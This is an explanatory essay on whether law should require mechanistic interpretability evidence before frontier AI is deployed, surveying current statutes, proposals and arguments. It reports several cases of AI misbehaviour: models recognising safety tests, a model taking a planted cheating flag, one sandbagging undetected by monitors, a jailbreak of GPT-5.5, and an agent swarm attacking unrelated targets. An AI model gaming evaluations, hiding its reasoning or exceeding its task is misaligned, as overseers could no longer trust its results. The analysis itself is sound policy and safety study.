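# Should mechanistic evidence be a legal precondition for deploying frontier AI?

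## What a requirement for mechanistic evidence would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Before releasing one, a developer normally tests how it behaves, including whether it will help someone build a weapon and how good it is at breaking into computers. Some people want the law to bar developers from releasing a frontier model until they have produced evidence about how it works inside. The evidence would come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that explains a model's behaviour by identifying the internal representations and computations that cause it.

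A rule like this shifts the burden of proof from regulators, who previously had to show that a product was dangerous, to producers, who must show that it is safe. The European Union did this to its chemical industry in 2006 with the REACH regulation, which requires companies to register their substances with safety data. The results of that law are some guide to what would happen if legislators did the same with AI, though much depends on what exactly developers would have to prove and with what evidence.

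### Why a trained model comes without an explanation

People write the rules that ordinary software follows, so if a bank's program refuses a payment, an engineer can look for the rule that refused it. A large language model also runs on code, but that code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The model's abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts a little at a time until the model predicts text well. No engineer decides what any one weight is for. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

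The developer has every weight and can record every step of the calculation, but lacks a description of it that a person could use. Sharkey and colleagues mention an example in which researchers trained a small network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 7 plus 8 makes 3. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as rotations and combines the angles. The researchers could not tell this from its answers, and understood the method only after examining the network's internal calculations.

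### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

Mechanistic evidence is evidence about a model's safety that researchers draw from its internal workings and check by intervening on them. Behavioural evidence comes only from what a model does in response to inputs. It includes benchmark scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. It also includes the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, since that too is output.

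Behavioral and mechanistic evidence can lead to different conclusions when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Some image classifiers identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Such a classifier would score well on a test set full of angling photographs. A photograph of a fish in water might expose the problem, but only if the tester thinks to try one, and with a general-purpose model there are very many situations that nobody thinks to try.

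People who look inside a network work mostly with activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. (Weights stay the same after training; activations change with every prompt.) Four terms come up constantly:

- A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical form. Features rarely coincide with single artificial neurons, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.
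- A circuit is a set of features or other components, with the connections between them, that carries out some piece of behaviour.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect whether a given kind of information is present in them.
- A causal intervention changes an activation while the model is running, to see whether the output changes with it.

In an example published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave one of their models the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or simply associated Dallas with Austin. Inside the model, the researchers found features for Texas that became active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with the features for California, the model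 answered "Sacramento". The original answer therefore depended at least partly on the intermediate step through Texas.

A probe would not have settled the matter. It could have shown that information about Texas was present in the activations, but information can be present without the model making any use of it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list this confusion of correlation with cause as the standard pitfall of probing, and they recommend following a probe with an intervention. The usual one is activation patching. Take the Dallas sentence as the clean prompt and the same sentence with "Oakland" in it as the corrupted prompt. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the activation of one component, *k*, with the value it had on the clean prompt. The score for that component is

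Δ(*k*) = *F*(corrupted run with *k* patched) − *F*(corrupted run),

where *F* measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer, Austin. A large Δ suggests that *k* helps to produce that answer. It does not yet establish a circuit. Lan and colleagues add a condition of minimality: if researchers take any one component out of the proposed circuit, what remains should match the full model's behaviour less well than before. Otherwise the circuit contains parts that do nothing.

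How much of a frontier model anyone can explain in this way is another matter, and at present it is a small part.

### A different demand: explaining one decision

Lawyers often take "explainable AI" to mean a person's right to learn why a machine-assisted decision went against them, which is different from mechanistic evidence. European law has such rights. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, lets a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

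The distinction follows one that Sharkey and colleagues draw within interpretability research, between explaining why a model made a particular decision and explaining how it solves a whole class of problems. They use the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the second. A right to an explanation belongs with the first. Whoever used the system explains the decision to one person afterwards, and a list of the factors that counted may satisfy the right. A mechanistic precondition would bind the developer before release and concern what the model might do across all its uses. Neither can replace the other, because a circuit diagram of how a model handles questions about pathogens would not help a rejected loan applicant, and the reasons for the rejection would not help anyone decide whether the model is safe to release.

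### Four strengths of demand

A legislature could require mechanistic evidence in at least four ways, some much more demanding for developers than others.

The lightest requirement would be a duty to disclose whatever interpretability work the developer did, most likely in a chapter of the system card, the technical document that companies publish alongside a new model. A developer that had done no such work could say so in one sentence and release the model anyway. The duty would still have some effect, because an empty chapter is embarrassing and a ban on misleading statements would discourage developers from padding it.

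A law could instead order a specified analysis. It might require the developer to look for features related to deception, intervene on them, and report what happened. The developer would hand over its protocol, the exact version of the model it studied, its data and all its results, including failures. It could release the model whatever the results were. Such a rule would be hard to write because small choices in an experiment can change the answer. Lan and colleagues explain that in activation patching, switching from probabilities to logits (the raw scores from which a model's probabilities are calculated) can change which components look most important, and a badly chosen corrupted prompt can push the network into states it would not normally enter. They suggest checks such as running the same method on a random model, where it should find nothing, and reporting results on random samples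 of data instead of hand-picked ones. If the regulation didn't cover these points, the developer could choose whichever version of the analysis gave the most favorable results.

A requirement to reach a specified finding goes much further. Suppose the law said that a model must contain no mechanism for recognising a safety test and behaving better during it. Showing that no such mechanism exists is harder than finding one, because researchers have to rule out every place it could be. The developer could not release the model until it had made the case that none exists, and a record of experiments would not be enough. It would also have to show how much of the network the analysis covered and how often the method misses mechanisms that researchers have planted on purpose, and give some argument about the part that remained unexplained.

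It is also unclear who would decide whether a finding holds. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study eventually found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Unlike scientists, a regulator facing a release date probably cannot wait for a third study.

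The remaining option is a certificate from an outside body, for which the developer mainly provides access rather than documents. The certifier has to run the model, read its activations and alter them. For that it needs technical documentation, computing power, help from the developer's staff and enough time, and the arrangement must not make the weights easier to steal. "Certified" could mean that a disclosure is complete, that an analysis followed the protocol, or that a finding is correct, so how demanding a certificate is depends on which of these the certifier vouches for.

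Any of the four can formally be a precondition, since the law can block a release until the required documents are filed. But the release depends on what is inside the model only if the law requires a specified finding or a certificate confirming one.

### The law in December 2026

Against that scale, existing laws require very little. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI statute, the European Union has its AI Act, and members of the US Congress have made three substantial proposals. None of the enacted laws makes mechanistic evidence a condition of deployment.

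| Law or proposal | Status | Interpretability or model internals | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Not mentioned | None; fines |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Not mentioned | Only if the developer has not filed a statement of identity and ownership |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Not mentioned in the framework and audit duties | None in those duties; fines |
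| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Evaluators' access may include activations | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Not mentioned in the July version's framework rules; verifiers propose their own methods | Yes, in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Depends on a new regulator's evaluations | Yes; approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Depends on a new regulator's evaluations | Yes |

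California acted first with SB 53 (reproduced in full in the AGORA archive, 2025), which covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer chooses its own methods, so it could comply by relying entirely on behavioural tests.

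Interpretability could become compulsory under this law in one way, through a developer's own commitments. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, stress that the commitments in a developer's framework are legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised in its framework to run a particular interpretability analysis before every release would therefore be legally required to run it, though other companies would not. It is doubtful that many companies would make such a promise, because a vaguer one carries less risk of a fine.

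New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, was stronger. AGORA's summary of that version, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), lists a prohibition on deployments that pose risks of critical harm. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that substantially overhauled the law, as the law firm Cooley recounts in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The remaining bar to deployment is administrative. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. The office that administers the act may also consider further reporting or publication requirements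 where these would help safety and transparency. That wording could plausibly stretch to a duty to disclose interpretability work, but it is much harder to read it as a power to demand a finding.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The statute, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an auditor with no financial interest in the developer to report each year from 2028 on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, and on the state of its internal controls. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary to do this. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the audits confirm that companies comply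 with their own standards. An auditor would therefore check interpretability work only if the company had committed to doing some. The state's attorney general enforces the act through penalties that Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), gives as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

All three states define deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access for developing or evaluating it. A precondition built on that definition would not apply to a model that a company used only internally, however heavily. The statutes deal with internal use separately, through periodic risk summaries that the developer sends to a state office.

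The European rules come closer to requiring evidence about a model's internals. The AI Act is based on the EU's product safety regime, but Kaminski and Selbst point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that its provisions on general-purpose AI were added later in the drafting and depart from that framework. The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells out what these involve. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

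According to Kodama and Chen, the Code calls for evaluators to have adequate access to the model, which "may include activations" along with logits, written reasoning and versions without the usual safeguards, so far as security allows. It recommends at least twenty business days for the work, and independent outside evaluators should normally take part. Of the items listed, only activations are essential to mechanistic evidence. The Code therefore allows for mechanistic analysis but does not require it. If interpretability became part of the state of the art in evaluation, the Act's general wording might come to require it, though nobody has tested that reading.

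Article 93 of the Act also gives the European Commission the power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that causes concern. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

Federal proposals in the United States now include approval in advance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations for advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version.

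The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have licensed "independent verification organizations" assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks, technologies and methods when applying for its licence, and could build its plan around interpretability or leave it out. It would lose its licence, however, if advances in technology made its methods obsolete for verifying that a developer had dealt with the risks. A verifier that relied on behavioural tests alone could therefore lose its licence once a better method existed, even if Congress had not specified that method.

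Separate talks have been under way in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, described a draft in September that would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text by then and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

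Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a true precondition, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would at least make access to weights and activations easier to arrange. Both proposals would create the pre-release check that a mechanistic precondition needs. The new regulator's choice of evaluations would determine whether developers had to provide behavioural results or evidence from inside the model.

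## The case for making it a condition of deployment

Very few people have called for a law that would make a model's release depend on mechanistic evidence, though many have given reasons that would support one. Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2025 that efforts to govern frontier AI rarely specify how to use an understanding of a model's mechanisms. The most explicit proposal, a short project outline from the United Kingdom, would require companies to obtain a certificate called an Interpretability Readiness Level before offering the most powerful models to British users.

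Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wants something close to this, though as a standard for evaluations rather than a law. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* he repeats his view that behavioural tests will probably be enough to judge a model's capabilities, but that judging its alignment (roughly, whether it has the goals its developers intended) will likely require mechanistic evaluation. He would require a deeper understanding of more capable models.

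*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes that auditors, certifiers and insurers rely on causal evidence from inside models. Developers would build in "audit hooks" that log which circuits contributed to a decision, and certifiers would repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version to check that its circuits still behaved as before. The paper is mostly about private arrangements, but it suggests that regulatory mandates could help align companies' economic incentives with safety.

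Other well-known statements support parts of this case without calling for mechanistic evidence as a legal condition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI systems will soon be so autonomous, and so central to the economy and national security, that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He rejected a mandate for now in the same essay. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators rigorously that their systems are safe before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Since "safe" is too vague to test, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) proposes starting with proofs that a system will not do plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself onto other computers. An explainer on the OECD's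 AI policy site also calls for developers to show "with high confidence" that their systems will respect such red lines. Neither proposal requires evidence from inside the model, although it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a system will never do something by sampling its output.

### The proposed British certificate

The Interpretability Readiness Level is so far only a plan for a project that would design the certificate. It starts from a gap in British law, which lets a company offer a high-risk model to people in the UK over the internet unless the model is part of something already regulated, such as a medical device. Under the plan, Parliament would pass a short act to create the requirement and leave the detail to secondary legislation.

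The threshold would match the one above which the EU's AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations. Developers would owe further evidence for systems that start tasks on their own, modify themselves, launch or delegate to other agents, or carry goals over from one task to the next. The evidence itself would be a mixture:

| Element of the certificate | What it involves | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
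| Risk-relevant coverage | Causal control over the components behind high-risk behaviour, including agency and self-modification | Mechanistic |
| Deception checks | Varying the oversight, looking for deliberate underperformance, planting irrelevant tasks as warning signals | Mostly behavioural |
| Robustness | Checking behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input | Behavioural |
| Anti-gaming | Secret tests that rotate, several red teams, small changes to the tests | Behavioural |
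| Access | Read-only examination of the model's parameters in a secure facility | Makes mechanistic work possible |

Accredited outside auditors would check the evidence in confidence, though the plan does not name who would sign the certificate. A company would not get a certificate if its evidence was incomplete, unreliable or easy to game. It could then offer British users only models weak enough to fall below the threshold. To enforce this, the authorities could order app stores, payment companies and search engines to stop supporting the service, and as a last resort order internet providers to block it.

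The plan shifts the burden of proof by refusing a certificate when evidence is incomplete, but it is much less definite about what would count as enough. Despite its name, it has no scale of levels and no pass mark for "causal control", which could mean anything from switching off one feature to explaining most of the network. The access rule also needs work, because read-only access would not let auditors change activations while the model runs.

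### Models that recognise a test

The main argument is that behavioural tests cannot rule out deceit by a model. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they answer, but you would not rely on it.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests for some dangerous behaviour and never sees it. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

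(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, it gives a bound of 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day, but the bound is valid, and the developer can lower it by running more tests.

The calculation only works if the tests are independent of one another and resemble what the model will meet in deployment. If the model can tell tests from deployment, it has two failure rates, one for situations it takes to be tests and another for situations it takes to be real. The 10,000 clean results put the first below 0.03% but put no limit on the second. Another million tests would only measure the first rate more precisely.

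*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a paper from the Global Priorities Institute, models the deployment decision as a game. Someone has to decide whether to deploy an AI agent that may be aligned or misaligned, and can test it first. If the agent knows when it is being tested, aligned and misaligned agents both do whatever makes deployment most likely and act differently only once deployed, so the test results cannot distinguish them.

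Real models recognise only some tests. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining (1 − *r*)*n* tests are informative, and the bound becomes 3/((1 − *r*)*n*).

| Share of 10,000 tests recognised | Informative tests | Upper bound on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 29% | 7,100 | 0.04% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
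| 100% | 0 | None |

If a model recognises half its tests, the bound only doubles, but the formula assumes that the recognised tests are a random selection. They probably are not, because a scenario that gives a model the chance to do something terrible is usually contrived and therefore easy to spot. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 tests offer such a chance, and the model recognises those 100. It has recognised 1% of the tests, but the developer has learned nothing about the failure it was looking for.

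Developers have been running into this problem for some time. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results for its Claude Haiku 4.5 model on scenarios that tested whether it would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. According to the system card, which Willison (2025) quotes, the model often wrote that it was being tested. The scenarios were also variants of just three stories, so even many runs would have been far from independent.

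OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a more recent case. For one test, OpenAI took difficult hacking problems, in which obtaining a string called a "flag" proves the problem solved, and planted a second flag in the test software, where taking it would be cheating. Astra never tried to take it, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so most of the time. But Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique posted that month. The newsletter Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded from its own tests that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of its alignment or misalignment.

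OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes much of this. It warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that when testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI takes this as a reason to develop alignment audits that go beyond reading the model's reasoning.

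None of this means that Astra behaves badly when it isn't being tested. A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, and OpenAI uses a separate term, "oversight gaming", for cases where a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the result. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This result probably deserves more weight, because tasks taken from ordinary work are presumably harder to recognise as tests than planted flags are.

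The best support for mechanistic evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, whose system card has a section on evaluation awareness that the model does not put into words. Researchers examined the model's activations during the main behavioural tests and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that it privately considered it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings, also breaks them down by turn of the conversation:

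| What researchers found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness of a test | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the output only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

Someone reading only the output would have noticed test awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed it in another 6.5%. Interpretability supplied something close to *r*, which the bound depends on and tests can't reliably provide. The measurement was incomplete, because the analysis of the model's activations did not clearly register awareness in most of the turns where the model openly mentioned a test. Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough, taken with its other evidence, to believe that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in extreme situations.

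Anthropic also tried inhibiting the internal representations of evaluation awareness. In principle this is the right experiment, because if a model behaves worse once researchers suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, some of its good behaviour depended on that suspicion. A law could require this experiment without requiring anyone to explain the whole network. The argument from evaluation awareness is therefore good support for requiring a specified analysis, but weaker support for requiring developers to show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism at all.

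### Who can produce the evidence

An outsider can send prompts to a commercial model and study the answers, but unless the weights are public, only the developer can look for the mechanisms that produce them. Supporters conclude that the developer should have to produce the evidence, because a regulator that had to prove danger would depend on the company it was investigating.

Even behavioural testing can fail for lack of access. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past all of a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), this left the public with only OpenAI's word for it. If the release had depended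 on the institute's approval, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to make that test possible.

A milder law could secure access, though, by requiring developers to open their models to inspectors while leaving them free to release. The argument also doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download. Independent researchers already have nearly all the access they need to study those models, but they lack a method for showing that dangerous mechanisms are absent. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that credible claims of this kind are still largely out of reach, even for open-weight models.

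### Creating demand for the research

Supporters reply that the methods are immature partly because no developer's revenue depends on them. A company that delays a model for six months to study its internals bears the whole cost, while much of the safety benefit goes to everyone else and a less careful rival may take its customers. If every company needs the evidence in order to sell, the careful company is no longer at a disadvantage, and interpretability becomes part of the cost of bringing a product to market. According to Russell, an important side-effect of such rules would be more research.

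A voluntary norm relies on persuasion. Amodei complained that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of new models and encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, but they were free to ignore him. Hubinger has a related worry about standards that rely on behavioural tests alone. He thinks that once passing them became synonymous with safety, it could be almost impossible to get companies to put real effort into making sure their models were not deceptive.

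Some commercial demand for interpretability already exists. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* that doubts about reliability could keep AI out of high-stakes uses, and Amodei mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. But customers like these mostly want reasons for particular decisions and fewer errors. They probably would not pay a developer to search for a mechanism that makes a model behave better during tests.

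The strength of the incentive would depend on the size of the market behind it. The British plan relies on the UK and the EU together having an economy about as large as that of the United States, which would make it expensive for companies to stay away. Britain alone would have much less leverage, and a company could block British users and carry on as before.

It is harder to say whether money and deadlines would produce the missing science. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A condition on sales might do a great deal of good if more staff and computing power could bring those dates forward, but if researchers are short of ideas, it would amount to a ban until someone had them. Hubinger's sliding scale would soften this by requiring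 little of weaker models and more as capabilities grow. REACH also made sales depend on evidence, so its record gives some idea of whether this kind of pressure improves the science.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Courts and regulators usually deal with dangerous products after the harm is done, by ordering recalls and awarding damages. These remedies work only if the product can still be recalled and someone can pay the damages. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it can't shut down other people's copies. Russell suggests that every copy of an open model would need to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down, which illustrates how hard a recall would be.

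For the most capable systems, waiting for evidence from use could mean waiting until a disaster has happened. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously, describes two problems with testing for the worst outcomes. Tests in a real environment could themselves cause irreversible harm, and in an artificial environment the agent may recognise the test and behave well. Capabilities that could cause such harm already exist. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the system card for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because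 recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about the risk.

Irreversibility alone is a reason to want good evidence of any kind before release. It favours mechanistic evidence only if behavioural tests are inadequate and looking inside the model works better. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider tests unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in AI agents that plan far ahead, and propose that nobody should be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones. A mechanistic precondition is more permissive than their proposal, since it lets a developer go ahead once it has the evidence.

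The argument also supports applying the condition earlier than the British plan does, because a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. OpenAI waited until Astra had passed alignment evaluations before using it more widely inside the company.

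## The case against, and the alternatives on offer

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei called ignorance of AI systems unacceptable but argued against a mandate. He hopes that interpretability will one day work like a brain scan, an "AI MRI" that shows whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power. But he thought it made no sense to require such scans, "at least at this stage", because it was not clear what a law should ask companies to do. Other critics doubt that a model's release should depend on the scans even if they work.

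### Writing the requirement

When Amodei wrote that, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and he believed even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. No company could have obeyed a law requiring it to examine every feature. It could have examined only the 3% or less that anyone knew how to find, and the dangerous features might have been among the rest.

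A law doesn't have to require a complete explanation, though. It could require a single experiment, such as inhibiting a model's representations of being in a test, and leave the details for later, as in the British plan. This works well if the law only requires that the analysis be done, but poorly if it requires a particular finding, because nobody can yet say what result would show that a model has no dangerous mechanism.

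Specific rules also go out of date, and interpretability has changed its methods several times. According to Amodei, researchers began by studying single neurons in image models, some of which corresponded to things like cars and wheels. This approach mostly failed in language models, so they turned to sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding combinations of neurons with a clearer meaning. By 2025 they were tracing circuits. A law passed in 2020 would probably have required companies to catalogue neurons, and they might still have to comply with it.

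A company that needs a certificate will also put its researchers to work on whatever the certifier accepts, even if they have better ideas. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that if future models are subject to a rigid list of safety requirements, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own voluntary policies, which it can rewrite more easily than Congress can amend a law.

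Supporters could write only the goal into the statute and let the regulator update the accepted methods. Looser wording, however, leaves more to someone's judgement of whether the evidence is good enough, so companies again don't know what they must do to comply. Supporters can also point out that research is already skewed towards what customers will pay for.

### What a pass would be worth

A certificate might reassure people more than it should. Suppose the probability that a model contains a dangerous hidden mechanism is *p*, and that the required analysis finds such a mechanism, if there is one, with probability *s*. Suppose also that the analysis never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the mechanism is there anyway is

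*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

If *p* is 10% and *s* is 90%, a clean result lowers the risk to about 1%. If *s* is only 30%, the risk falls to about 7%. The certificate looks the same in both cases, and at present a regulator could not tell them apart. A weak certificate could even raise the overall risk if it led the developer or its customers to relax other precautions, such as monitoring.

Behavioural tests have the same problem, yet people still rely on them. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the detection rate *s* may be close to zero. Researchers can at least estimate *s* for a mechanistic method by planting mechanisms in models and counting how many the method finds, though the estimate may be too high because planted mechanisms could be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that requires only a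 "pass", but much weaker against one that makes developers publish the method's detection rate with the result.

### Products that work without an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics work. Drug regulators mainly want trials that show a medicine to be safe and effective, and they will approve one whose mechanism is unknown. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, takes a similar view of AI. He told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and that some of the most effective safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, work without anyone looking inside the model. He warned against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully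 understand its internals.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) develop this into a detailed argument in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They accept that evidence about a model's mechanisms is relevant to whether anyone should deploy it, which they call the open-box principle, but they reject the stronger claim that this evidence should decide the matter. They argue that evidence about how a system solves a task does not establish that someone should have the authority to use it in a particular setting.

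Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains reach decisions. They rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability for mistakes and the power to take away a licence. An opaque model that writes mathematical proofs can be usable if a proof checker verifies every step. A diagnostic model that researchers understood completely could still be unfit for a hospital if nobody monitored its errors after installation or was accountable for them.

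Konrad and colleagues also want permission to attach to a use rather than to a model, because models are good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one complex managerial problem. For each deployment *d*, they would check six conditions: a defined area of use, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. Each condition *i* scores *v*ᵢ(*d*) = 1 if it is in place and documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

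VC(*d*) = min *v*ᵢ(*d*).

One zero is therefore enough to withhold permission, however good the rest of the evidence is. This is a strict rule. In a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, the documents for only 62 included a forward-looking study of performance after release, so most of the others would presumably fail on monitoring.

One weakness in the comparison with drugs and surgeons is that a model can fake good intentions if it recognises that it is being tested. A drug acts the same way inside and outside a trial, so a good trial predicts its effects in ordinary use. Surgeons know when they are being examined, but the examination mostly measures skill, which is hard to fake. A model that passes by faking may also then run in millions of copies at once. Konrad and colleagues concede much of this, agreeing that mechanistic inspection is plausibly the most direct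 way to detect a deceptive objective. They call it necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal.

They still deny that it should be a general condition, because understanding a model does not mean being able to control it. They cite a clinical experiment in which researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model far more reliably than the model acted on it in its answers, a gap of 53 percentage points. That result is discouraging for efforts to repair a model by editing its internals. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to detect a problem, not fix it. The experiment arguably supports inspection, because the model's internals held information that its answers did not show.

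Requiring permission for each use works for a hospital or a lender, which can answer for a model it has chosen to install, but it works less well when a model acts outside its assigned job. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Carefully defining the agents' area of use would not have stopped them.

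### Who would gain from the rule

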